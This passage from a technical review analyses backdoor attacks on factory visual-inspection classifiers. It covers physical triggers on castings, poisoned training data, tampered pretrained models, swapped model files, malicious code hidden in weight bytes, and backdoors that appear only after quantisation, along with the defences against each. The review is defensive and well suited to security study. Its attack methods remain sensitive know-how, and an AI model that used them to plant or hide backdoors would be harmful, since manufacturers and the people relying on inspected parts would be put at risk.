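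The success rates of 94.86% with correct labels and 94.29% with wrong labels need some caution. All the percentages fit a test set of 175 crack frames, about as many as one weld would provide, so the two results probably differ by a single frame. Each rate is also the best of nine combinations of spot size, brightness and position. With correct labels, a spot only ten levels dimmer cut the rate to 69.14%. With wrong labels, moving the spot from the centre to a corner cut it to between 46% and 67%.

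A model that misses 94% of crack frames can still raise an alarm on a cracked weld, because the camera takes many frames of each weld. In the video that Huo and colleagues show, the first alarm came 122 frames late with wrong labels (frame 1,654 instead of 1,532) and 132 frames late with correct labels. At 778 frames a second, this is a delay of 0.16 to 0.17 seconds. The laser moved at one metre a minute, so it welded another 2.6 to 2.8 millimetres of the 100-millimetre seam before the alarm. A plant that rejects a weld after any alarm would still have rejected this one. The castings program is more exposed in this respect, because it takes only one picture of each part.

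The most important limitation is that the researchers added the light digitally to both the training and the test frames instead of shining a lamp on a weld. Real light reflects unevenly from metal, and a diode laser of up to 100 watts was already illuminating this weld for the camera. The study shows that a network can learn such a spot as a trigger, but not that someone could produce the spot with a lamp. *LASERGUIDER* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using real laser light as a trigger, partly because an attacker can switch it on from a distance and leave nothing behind.

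### Real objects in front of the camera

For the one physical test in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but a single photograph is little evidence of how reliable such triggers are.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test with face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. Ten volunteers posed for 3,205 photographs, with and without seven kinds of objects. The researchers gave the target person's label to photographs containing one chosen object, and fine-tuned the last two layers of three pretrained networks. These marked photographs made up 25% of the training set in the results below.

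| Trigger | VGG16: clean accuracy | VGG16: attack success | DenseNet: clean accuracy | DenseNet: attack success | ResNet50: clean accuracy | ResNet50: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 100% | – | 100% | – | 99% | – |
| Coloured dot stickers | 98% | 100% | 90% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| White tape | 98% | 98% | 94% | 81% | 97% | 95% |
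| Earrings | 92% | 69% | 63% | 85% | 89% | 58% |

Dots and tape, the two triggers most like ordinary factory marks, worked well, but on two of the networks the dots lowered clean accuracy by nine or ten points, which a normal test would show. The attacks required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data, equivalent to 1,500 to 2,500 casting images. In a small side experiment with nine kinds of objects and a smiley sticker as the trigger, poisoning 10% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed over 90% of the time.

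The earrings failed because of their position. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved them onto the face, success rose from 69% to 99%, and sunglasses became less effective when moved off the face. This result may not apply to a mark on the fixture next to a casting. The researchers did not retrain the networks' early layers, which had learned from faces and so may have passed on little about anything beside the face. In the digit test in *BadNets*, where training changed the whole network, a pixel in an empty corner worked almost perfectly. A mark beside the part is probably a greater risk when a factory trains all the layers than when it fine-tunes only the last few.

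Studies disagree about whether a model trained on images with a digitally added trigger will respond to the real object. Wenger and colleagues found that real sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well as digital ones. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks with a fixed mark became far less effective when its position or appearance changed. *BadDet+* (2026) cites similar problems with object detectors, for example on traffic signs. A car's camera records signs from many distances and in all weather, while a casting sits in a fixture under a constant lamp. An inspection line therefore gives a physical trigger unusually good conditions. A foundry that sends marked sample castings avoids the mismatch between digital and real triggers, since both the training images and the later ones show real marks.

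Newer attacks try to make triggers work under more varied conditions or attract less attention. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug as the trigger and trains an object detector on pictures of it at several angles, sizes and positions. In *Phantom*, the trigger is the overlap of two ordinary objects. When a person stands in front of a car, for instance, the detector labels the person as a pizza. *Phantom* requires the attacker to control the training process, is sensitive to the size and position of the objects, and works only on detectors that discard overlapping boxes in a certain way. It does not carry over directly to a classifier that sorts castings into good and defective.

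In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues paint traffic signs with fluorescent ink that is invisible until lit by an ultraviolet lamp. With 5% of the training images poisoned, digital versions of the trigger succeeded about 97% of the time on average. In outdoor tests with real ink, the attack worked better at night than by day, because daylight overpowered the lamp at longer distances. An inspection station is close to the part and often shielded from daylight, which would suit this attack. But someone would have to install an ultraviolet lamp, unless the plant already uses one to look for cracks.

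*SHM when cyberattacks cross the physical divide* (2026), from the French research institute CEA-List, also reports a backdoor with a physical trigger in an industrial setting. A physical signal activates the backdoor in a system that monitors structures through sensors. The system analyses sensor signals instead of images, so the work provides little evidence of how a camera-based system would respond to a mark.

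### Backdoors in anomaly detectors

*BadSAD* attacks a detector called DeepSAD, which turns each image into a point in feature space and uses its squared distance from a centre c as the anomaly score:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Training pulls normal images towards the centre and pushes known anomalies away from it. The trigger is four white squares in the corners of the image, applied with the same mask formula as a BadNets patch. The attacker puts it only on normal images, so all the labels are correct.

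Marked training images alone are not enough. Suppose the detector accepts anything within a distance of 2 from the centre, and a defective part is at a distance of 10. If the trigger brings the part 3 closer, it is still at 7, and the detector rejects it. The *BadSAD* attacker therefore changes the training loss too. The new loss keeps anomalies outside the boundary but closer to it, for example at 4, so that the trigger can bring them to 1. It also gathers the marked images into a tight cluster, which makes the trigger easier to learn.

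| Attack success rate | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack during training | 0% | 2.3% | 26.6% |
| Marked normal images only | 4.3% | 18.5% | 54.6% |
| Marked anomalies labelled "normal" | 84.8% | 80.1% | 71.0% |
| Marked normal images and a changed loss | 97.1% | 92.9% | 86.7% |

The first row gives the share of marked anomalies that a clean detector already missed. On CIFAR-10 this was more than a quarter, so the attack accounts for only part of the 86.7%. The changed loss also lowered the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.774 to 0.675, a drop that a user with a reliable test set would probably notice. On the digits, the AUROC fell only from 0.976 to 0.962.

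The third row matters most for a factory that trains its own detector, because that attack needs wrong labels but no control over the training program. It still succeeded 71% to 85% of the time. An integrator could use the full attack. None of the tests used factory images. Each treated a single class, such as the digit 3, as normal and everything else as an anomaly, and a 7 differs from a 3 far more than a cracked casting differs from a sound one.

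PatchCore should be harder to backdoor in this way, because its score depends only on the most unusual patch. Suppose the training set includes good castings with blue dots, so a dot scores only 1. A hairline crack elsewhere on the casting still scores 8, above the threshold of 5, and PatchCore rejects the part. If someone puts a cracked casting with a dot among the good ones, PatchCore may pass similar cracks with or without a dot, which is ordinary data poisoning rather than a backdoor. This follows from PatchCore's scoring rule, but neither *BadSAD* nor the welding study tested it. The protection would be weaker if the mark were close enough to the crack to affect the features of the same patch.

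### Shortcuts without an attacker

A model can learn a trigger that nobody planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on untampered ImageNet data label the picture "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Huo and colleagues point out that stray light could cause a welding model to fail.

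The castings program could learn such a shortcut from the way its makers collect images. Suppose they photograph good castings on the line, where a lamp leaves a patch of glare on the metal. Defects are too rare to wait for, so they photograph the defective castings later on a bench, without the glare. Glare appears in all 9,500 good images and in none of the 500 defective ones. The model can reach perfect accuracy without learning what a crack looks like, and it will also score 100% on test images if they come from the same two places. Every casting on the line has glare, so the model may pass all 50 defective castings each day.

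A weaker correlation can also cause missed defects. For example, one of the line's fixtures might have a visible scratch that appears in 3,000 of the 9,500 good images but in only 3 of the 500 defective ones. The scratch is then about 53 times as common among good castings as among defective ones. If the model treats the scratch as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds that a casting is good by 53. A cracked casting that the model would otherwise rate 95% likely to be defective, at odds of 19 to 1, is instead rated 73% likely to be good. The model would miss many cracks in castings held in that fixture that it would catch in other fixtures.

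Shortcuts can also make a model rely on the wrong sign of a defect. If inspectors chalk a cross on each rejected casting before someone photographs it for the training set, the model may learn that crosses mean "defective". On the line, the camera photographs castings before anyone has chalked them, so the crosses the model relied on are missing.

An accidental shortcut is as useful to a dishonest supplier as a planted backdoor. The supplier doesn't need access to the training data and only has to notice that castings with a certain mark keep passing. The factory can look for shortcuts by photographing a few castings with known defects in every fixture, under every lamp and with each of the marks normally found on the line. The same test would expose a planted backdoor only if the attacker's trigger were one of those marks.

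## Backdoors that arrive with a pretrained model or a replaced model file

A factory can photograph every casting itself, label every image correctly and still install a model with a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists six points at which a backdoor can get into a model. Two are the collection of training data and joint training with other companies. The other four are the training code, a contractor's training run, a pretrained model and the finished model after installation, and an attacker can use any of these four without touching the images that the factory collects. Tampering with a widely used training library requires the least access, because the attacker never needs to see the data or the network, and it could reach the most victims.

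### A contractor's training run

Gu and colleagues describe a client who sends training images and a network design to a trainer, and accepts the returned weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on images the trainer has not seen. The trainer can add marked images, change the training settings or set weights by hand, as long as the network still reaches that accuracy on clean images. If the castings contract requires 97% and a network without a backdoor would reach 99%, the trainer can let the network misclassify 40 more of the 2,000 test images to make the backdoor stronger.

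The contractor also knows that the target class should be "good", and the client usually installs the model as delivered. The publisher of a pretrained model has neither advantage. Because the original classes don't include castings, the factory will replace at least the last layer and then train the network on its own clean images. A backdoor therefore has to survive that training.

### From American to Swedish traffic signs

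Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could survive when a network was retrained for a new task. They took a backdoored network that recognised three classes of American traffic signs and adapted it to five classes of Swedish signs. As was common practice, they kept the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrained the final three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. They counted the attack as a success if the new network was accurate on clean signs and inaccurate on marked ones, whatever wrong answer it gave.

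| Swedish network made from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| A network with a backdoor | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, trigger response amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The network with the backdoor was slightly more accurate on clean signs than the network without one, so it would have scored higher on a normal test. The trigger lowered its accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the network without the backdoor. The researchers also made an amplified version by multiplying the weights leading into the neurons that reacted only to the trigger. On signs with the trigger, this version scored 25 percentage points below the network without the backdoor, which is the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract. Amplification also lowered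 accuracy on clean signs.

A drop in accuracy on images with the trigger does not prove that a network has a backdoor. The clean network's accuracy on warning signs fell from 68.1% to 50.8% when the trigger was present, perhaps because the trigger covered part of the sign.

The same paper looked at how people obtained pretrained networks in 2017. The most popular collection linked to 39 models, and 22 of the linked pages gave no checksum, a short code calculated from a file and used to check whether the file has changed. For one well-known network, the checksum did not match the download, and none of the 24 user comments on that page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the publisher had forgotten to update the checksum, but replacing the model file would also have caused a mismatch.

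### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

Suppose a neuron in a frozen layer has an activation *a* of 20 when the trigger is present and 0 on every clean image. The new last layer multiplies *a* by a weight *w* and adds the result to *z*, the evidence that a casting is good. For one training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to this weight is

∂L/∂w = (p − y) · a

Here *p* is the network's confidence in "good", and *y* is 1 if the label is "good" and 0 otherwise. On clean images *a* is 0, so the gradient is 0 and *w* keeps its random starting value, whether the factory trains on 100 clean images or 10,000. The exception is when the training program also shrinks all weights a little at each step, as many do.

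The attacker doesn't control that random value. If *w* is 0.3, the trigger adds 6 to *z*, which raises the score of a clearly defective casting from −4 to 2, and the model classifies it as good with 88% confidence. If *w* is −0.3, *z* falls to −10 and the model rejects the casting with even more confidence. An attacker who plants such a backdoor in a public network can therefore change the castings model's output but can't be sure that the model will pass bad parts. Someone who can copy the finished model file could find out whether the trigger raises or lowers *z*.

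If the user trains all the layers, the early layers change and the neuron may no longer respond to the trigger. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an older attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user trained every layer. But according to *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), users generally freeze the pretrained part of the network or adjust it only slightly.

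An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into the final layers of a finished classifier by making small changes to a few groups of weights, as Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on at least 93% of marked images, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate by varying amounts across networks and image sets, and the researchers consider it unreliable as the only defence. Replacing the final layers should remove this kind of backdoor, since the attacker changed nothing else.

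### A backdoor designed for fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues built a backdoor that appears only after the user has fine-tuned the network. The attacker collects images similar to those the user will have and calculates a trigger that works on several simulated fine-tuned copies. The attacker then trains the network on both the user's expected task and the trigger, and afterwards trains it to stop responding to the trigger. In a test with aerial photographs in 45 classes, the published network assigned 0.01% of images containing the trigger to the target class before fine-tuning, and 87% after ordinary fine-tuning of all layers on clean images. Four earlier attacks reached at most 22% in the same test.

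The researchers attribute much of this to training the backdoor together with the user's task. The model's response to the trigger then depends on features that the task also needs, so fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite that response.

The experiment with tissue samples most resembles inspection, because it has two classes and the attack's target class is "no tumour", the equivalent of "good". Among tumour images that the network had classified correctly, the trigger changed the answer to "no tumour" for 72% with ResNet-50 and 40% with DINOv2, a newer and larger network. The usual success rate also counts images that had no tumour and tumour images that the network had already missed. By that measure, one of the earlier attacks scored 57%, although it changed the answer for only 2% of tumour images.

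The attack depends on how well the attacker guesses the user's task. It still worked when the attacker and user had aerial photographs from different collections. But when the attacker prepared for photographed house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the success rate was 0.04%, even though the ten classes were the same. A stranger who publishes a general-purpose network is unlikely to have suitable pictures of castings. An integrator might have the factory's own pictures, but fine-tuning can erase the backdoor if most of the images used to plant it are also in the user's training set with correct labels.

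The trigger is also a calculated pattern spread over the whole image, so a foundry could not simply put it on a casting.

Some companies avoid reusing a supplier's weights through distillation, which means training a new, smaller network to copy the old one's answers on clean images. The smaller network also helps when the inspection computer is slow. A conventional backdoor tends not to transfer to the new network, because clean images hardly activate the parts of the old network that respond to the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that uses parts of the network that ordinary images also activate, so the new network can learn it from clean images alone. The backdoor may not transfer if those images lack the patterns it relies on.

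### Backdoors in the network's structure

All the backdoors so far are in the weights. An attacker can also add operations to the network that have no trainable weights. In the design by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, an extra path runs from the input image straight to a late layer, past everything in between. If h(x) stands for the features that the normal network passes to its last layer, the altered network passes on

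h′(x) = h(x) + A(x)

A(x) is almost 0 for ordinary images and very large for images with the trigger.

Retraining may leave this path in place because A(x) has no weights to adjust. A(x) also adds almost nothing on clean images, so it causes no errors there for training to correct. Replacing the last layer doesn't remove the path either, because the path joins the network just before that layer.

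The attacker again can't be certain which class a marked casting will get after retraining. A(x) adds the same large number to every feature, and the new last layer multiplies each feature by its own weight. The casting therefore gets whichever class has the larger sum of weights, which could be "good" or "defective".

Ma and colleagues designed their trigger to be invisible. It changes each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, which is far too little to reproduce on a casting. They note that earlier structural backdoors needed visible triggers, which would be more practical on a production line.

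A structural backdoor is easier to remove than one in the weights. Engineers can eliminate the extra path by copying only the weights into a network structure from another source. The path also appears in the file's list of operations, whereas a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers among millions of others.

### The model file on the inspection computer

An attacker who can replace the model file after installation doesn't need to interfere with training. The inspection program typically loads this file from a folder on the computer when it starts. If it checks only that the file has the right format and the expected input and output sizes, it will run any model that fits, so anyone who can write to the folder can choose the model. An attacker could also tamper with the file earlier, during conversion to the format that the program uses.

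#### Adding a branch

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, showed on Android phones that this doesn't require the original training data or any retraining of the model. They added a second, very small network g to the model file to look for the trigger, and a switch that chooses the final answer:

answer(x) = t if g(x) > 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

Here f is the original model and t is the class the attacker has chosen. The attack leaves the original weights unchanged. The attacker trains the small network on a few photographs of the trigger pasted into public images, so they can prepare it without seeing the victim's model. The switch sets the output directly, so the altered model returns t whenever the small network detects the trigger.

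To test the detection, the researchers asked 30 people to photograph three kinds of trigger in everyday scenes.

| Trigger | Marked photographs detected | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Warning icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 98.0% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% |

At most 89.3% of the marked photographs set off the backdoor. The 93.5% success rate in the abstract is the detector's accuracy on marked and unmarked photographs together, for the easiest trigger. The backdoor should work more often on an inspection line, where conditions are steadier.

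The added branch slowed five well-known networks by less than 2 milliseconds per image. It also lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because it sometimes detected a trigger that wasn't there. The loss would be smaller for castings. If the branch mistakenly detects a trigger on 1% of castings and outputs "good", it changes nothing for the good ones and passes one of the 100 defective castings in the test set, which lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

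Li and colleagues then collected 43,507 Android apps, found 116 that contained suitable model files, and tried to alter them automatically. They succeeded with 54, including apps for payments, face recognition and skin cancer screening. They counted an alteration as successful if the app still ran without crashing, whether or not they had triggered the backdoor. They describe the backdoor working in three apps, one of which identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. VirusTotal flagged none of the altered apps.

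Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps protected against repackaging, for example by a check of the developer's signature. Another 18 had model files that the tool could not decode, eight took inputs other than colour images, and two used a number format that did not fit the added branch. The researchers considered only the protection against repackaging a real obstacle and thought a better tool would overcome the rest.

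#### Retraining the weights

Anyone who compares the file's structure with the original can see an extra branch. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) therefore left the structure unchanged in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*. They rebuilt trainable versions of models found in apps, retrained them on data that included poisoned images, and converted them back. Their trigger is a faint pattern that a separate network calculates for each image.

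From 38,387 apps they extracted 89 models, 40 of which were image classifiers. They attacked the 11 whose classes they could identify, because they needed the class names to know which images to collect. One of the 11 recognises rotten fruit, a task similar to factory inspection. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

| | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 91.2% | – |
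| Added branch, as in DeepPayload | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Retrained weights, white square as trigger | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| Retrained weights, faint calculated pattern | 91.2% | 96.4% |

The plain white square did almost as well as the calculated pattern, so most of the advantage over the added branch came from retraining. The square's success matters for inspection because a supplier can put a white sticker on a casting but not a pattern calculated for each photograph. The attack with the faint pattern also raised clean accuracy in five of the 11 models, perhaps because they had been trained on extra images. A factory that compared only the accuracy of the old and new files might prefer the one with the backdoor.

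The two studies report very different losses of accuracy from an added branch. Li and colleagues measured a loss of 0.9 percentage points, but when Wei and colleagues repeated the DeepPayload attack, the large networks ResNet50 and VGG16 lost about 35. Wei's team suggests that larger networks are more sensitive to the added parts, but this is hard to believe because the branch leaves the original calculation alone and can cause an error only by firing when it shouldn't. The losses are consistent with a branch that fired on about 54% of clean images in both large networks, but on only 8% and 11% in the two small ones. The standard versions of these large networks scale pixel values differently from the small ones, so the branch may have received numbers it was not trained on. If so, the repeat attack was careless, and a careful attacker would reduce the model's accuracy less.

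### From phones to inspection computers

Both studies attacked phone apps, but a model on a desktop computer has the same basic weakness. Anyone who can rewrite the model file can change the calculation it describes.

Replacing the model file may even be easier on a desktop than on Android. An Android app is a signed package, so Li and colleagues had to take each one apart and rebuild it, and most of their failures occurred during that process. Inspection software often keeps the model in a separate file. Replacing that file leaves the program unchanged, so a signature on the program would not reveal the swap.

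Makers of inspection software often have their own file formats, and an unusual format offers some protection against an automatic tool. It offers less protection against an insider, because someone with a copy of the maker's training software can train a model with a backdoor and export it as a valid file.

The model file is harder to reach in a factory than in a phone app, which anyone can download, alter and offer to the public. An attacker targeting the castings line needs access to the inspection computer or to the server that distributes its models, and must also be able to mark castings. The success rate of 54 in 116 is therefore weak evidence of how many inspection programs would accept a replaced model, and neither study tested any.

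There is still little research on changing installed models compared with research on stealing them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 on models in phones, small computers and connected devices. Their selection table lists 61 studies, although the introduction gives 71. Of the 61, 17 describe attacks, and the review classes two of those as attacks on a model's integrity. About half of the defences protect against model theft. The review did not set out to cover desktop software, so it is not enough to determine how well inspection programs resist a replaced model file.

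One of the two integrity studies is DeepPayload. The other describes an attack on the code that prepares images for the model, which leaves the model file unchanged. The attack worked in 81.56% of 320 apps. On the castings line, similar tampering could blur each photograph just enough to hide hairline cracks. The factory would then ship cracked castings even though the model file was identical to the approved one.

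### Malicious code in a model file

A backdoor changes only a model's answers. It can make the program pass a cracked casting, but it can't copy drawings from the computer or encrypt the disk, because the network only does arithmetic on images. Ordinary malicious code, which a model file can also carry, is a separate danger.

Hua, Bai and colleagues hid malicious code in the weights of models in phone apps (*MalModel*, 2024). A weight stored as a 32-bit number has more precision than the model needs. Changing the last of its four bytes alters the value by about 0.003% at most, so that byte can hold part of the malicious code. In one test, a model of 4.73 megabytes held 2.09 megabytes of malicious code and lost only 0.4% in accuracy. The method worked in 24 of 58 apps, and VirusTotal flagged none of them.

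Hidden code of this kind does nothing by itself, because the network uses the altered bytes only as slightly different weights. Hua and colleagues also had to change the software that runs the model so that it would extract and start the code. They used a backdoor to start the code only when the trigger appeared in the camera image. An attacker who can alter the inspection program in this way already has a good deal of control over the computer, and mainly gains a hiding place that virus scanners may miss.

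Some file formats are dangerous even without such a change to the program. Files in Python's pickle format, which the PyTorch training library has long used for saving models, can contain commands that run as soon as a program opens them, unless the program restricts what it will load. An engineer who opens a downloaded model in this format to test it on castings could infect the training workstation before testing a single image. A standard ONNX file contains no such commands, so opening one should not run any code unless the loading program has a flaw, but the model in the file can still have a backdoor.

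## What quantisation does to a backdoor

An inspection model is often quantised after training, before it is used on the production line. Quantisation rounds the weights, which changes almost all of them slightly. This could destroy a backdoor planted during training, leave it intact or switch it on. It can also interfere with the tools that look for backdoors.

### Rounding four weights by hand

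Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, give the usual formula for storing a weight w with b bits:

Q(w) = s · clamp(round(w/s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

The converter divides each weight by a step size s and rounds the result to the nearest integer. It then clamps the integer, replacing any value outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range. The model file holds the integers and s, and multiplying them gives the rounded weights. The step size is often the largest absolute weight in the layer divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, where b is the number of bits per integer, and in that case no weight needs clamping.

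For a layer whose largest weight is 0.70, s is 0.1 at 4 bits and about 0.0055 at 8 bits:

| Original weight | Integer at 4 bits | Rounded weight | Integer at 8 bits | Rounded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 127 | 0.7000 |
| −0.34 | −3 | −0.30 | −62 | −0.3417 |
| 0.26 | 3 | 0.30 | 47 | 0.2591 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.0386 |

Quantisation moves each weight by at most half a step, but small changes can add up. Suppose that when the trigger is present, a neuron adds the second and third weights and a constant of 0.04, and outputs the sum only if it is positive. With the original weights, the sum is −0.34 + 0.26 + 0.04 = −0.04, so the neuron outputs nothing. At 4 bits, the sum is −0.30 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.04, so the neuron responds to the trigger. At 8 bits, the sum is about −0.04 again, so the neuron outputs nothing.

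A neuron in a real network may add up a thousand such terms. With the 8-bit step of 0.0055 and inputs of 1, a thousand rounding errors with random signs typically add up to about 0.05. If they all have the same sign, they can add up to 2.8. An attacker who controls the training can make the errors share a sign, which ordinary training does not do.

### Ordinary backdoors usually survive

Pandey and Ye trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They used the BadNets attack with a 3-by-3-pixel white square as the trigger, and poisoned 10% of the training images.

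| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, attack success rate | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| GTSRB, clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| GTSRB, attack success rate | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The 8-bit results match the full-precision ones to the last digit, which suggests that the conversion changed very little. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantisation, which normally converts fully connected layers and leaves convolutional layers at full precision. In ResNet-18, only the last layer is fully connected, and for ten classes it has 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. If they kept the default settings, their 8-bit models were still almost entirely full-precision, and their results are weak evidence about the effects of 8-bit rounding.

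Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, because their code also rounds the convolutional layers. They planted ordinary backdoors in three kinds of network on each of two image sets. At 8 bits, the attack success rate was at least 96% in all six cases. At 4 bits, it stayed above 88% in three cases and fell to 34.9%, 4.2% and 0% in the other three, where clean accuracy also fell by more than ten percentage points.

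Rounding weights to 8 bits has little effect on a backdoor because it changes each weight so little. In the blue-dot example, the dot's weight of 8 raises a cracked casting's score from −4 to 4. If the largest weight in that layer is 10, 8-bit rounding changes the dot's weight by at most 0.04, and the model still passes the casting with 98% confidence. Rounding to 4 bits changes the weight by at most 0.71, which leaves the confidence at 96% or more. In a deep network, errors from many layers combine, so 4-bit rounding sometimes breaks a backdoor, but it may also ruin the inspection model's accuracy.

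### Backdoors that work only after rounding

An attacker who controls the training can also make a model that ignores the trigger at full precision and responds to it once someone quantises the model. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, summarise the training loss of such attacks as a sum of four terms:

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · ℓ(f(T(x)), y) + β · ℓ(f_Q(x), y) + γ · ℓ(f_Q(T(x)), t)

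Here ℓ is the usual loss for one image, f is the full-precision model and f_Q is its quantised copy. The first two terms train the full-precision model to give the correct class y with or without the trigger. The other two train the quantised copy to give the correct class on clean images and the target class t on images with the trigger. The numbers α, β and γ set the balance between the terms.

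Rounding has no useful gradient, because a slightly larger weight usually rounds to the same integer and leaves the quantised copy's answers unchanged. Attackers get around this with a method that honest developers often use to help a model cope with rounding. The program simulates rounding during training, but calculates the gradient as if rounding left the weights unchanged.

Hong and colleagues tested the attack with a white square as the trigger. Evans and Tanner repeated the experiment in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) and averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. A model without a backdoor would score about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class.

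| Network | Study | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Hong and colleagues | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | Evans and Tanner | 24.4% | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| MobileNetV2 | Hong and colleagues | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | Evans and Tanner | 11.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| VGG16 | Hong and colleagues | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| VGG16 | Evans and Tanner | 12.8% | 12.8% | 90.3% |

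The replication confirms the main result and its exception, VGG16, whose backdoor stayed inactive at 8 bits. On Tiny ImageNet, the VGG16 backdoor did become active at 8 bits, but its success rate in the replication averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, so it probably failed completely in some runs. The clean accuracy of the replicated ResNet18 models fell only from 92.6% to 92.3% at 8 bits, which would not make anyone suspicious.

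Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, considered a public repository that scans each model before publishing it, and a user who then quantises the model without scanning it again. Their backdoors succeeded 74% to 99.9% of the time at 8 bits, depending on the network and the images. When they calibrated the quantisation with unrelated photographs of house numbers, average success rates still ranged from 56% to 99%. A factory would therefore not protect itself by calibrating with its own photographs of castings.

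Other ways of compressing a model can also activate a backdoor. Tian and colleagues did it by pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network, and Evans and Tanner did it by simplifying the last layer's table of weights. Evans and Tanner also calculated how far the weights must move before the model's answer for a given image can change. For one image, they estimated that pruning up to 10% of the weights could not change the answer, and in practice it changed at 17%. A factory can't use this calculation to show that a model has no backdoor, because it would need an image with the attacker's trigger.

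For the castings program, this attack would most likely come from a contractor whose client scans the full-precision model before converting it. If the client accepts a finished 8-bit file, the contractor can plant an ordinary backdoor with less effort. The attacker may not need to control the training. *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (Huynh et al., 2024) describes a version that requires only poisoned training images and no knowledge of the victim's model.

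A publisher of pretrained models would find it harder to plant a backdoor that appears only after quantisation. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network on a small set of clean images, the backdoor no longer appeared after quantisation. Retraining only the last layer for a new task didn't fully remove it. The new model assigned 70% of images with the trigger to a single class, but not the one the attacker had chosen. A casting marked with the trigger could therefore end up in either class, as with other backdoors in pretrained networks.

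### Changing how the weights round

These backdoors depend on whether each weight rounds up or down, so a defender can disrupt them by rounding some weights the other way. If the converter stores −0.34 as −0.40 instead of −0.30, the neuron in the four-weight example has a sum of −0.06 and does not activate.

Li and colleagues first reversed the rounding only where the errors were largest. At 8 bits, reversing 10% cut the attack success rate to nearly zero. At 4 bits, the results fluctuated and clean accuracy could fall sharply. Their finished method, EFRAP, therefore chooses which weights to reverse while keeping each layer's output on clean images close to the original. It needs unlabelled clean images equal to about 1% of the training set, which would be 100 photographs of castings. The factory's converter must also allow rounding other than to the nearest value.

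Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, avoid that requirement by changing the weights before conversion. Their method, QVec, quantises the model once, measures how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weight in the opposite direction by α times that distance. An ordinary converter then produces the final file. For α = 1, the weights −0.34 and 0.26 become −0.38 and 0.22, which round to −0.40 and 0.20 at 4 bits. If the step size s stays the same, a weight rounds the other way whenever its original error was larger than s/(2(1 + α)). QVec therefore works much like EFRAP's first version, reversing the rounding of the weights with the largest errors.

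Yang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero with little loss of accuracy. However, they choose the α with the lowest attack success rate, which can't be measured without the trigger, and they assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger. A factory could therefore check only that a given α preserves accuracy, not that it is large enough to stop the attack. Neither method targets ordinary backdoors, which don't depend on rounding.

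### When the converter adds the backdoor

An attacker can also exploit the freedom to choose how weights round. In the four-weight example at 4 bits, three weights lie between two steps and could round up or down, which allows eight different files. Each file keeps every weight within one step of its original value. A layer with a thousand such weights allows 2^1000 files, and some of them may contain a backdoor that nobody trained into the model.

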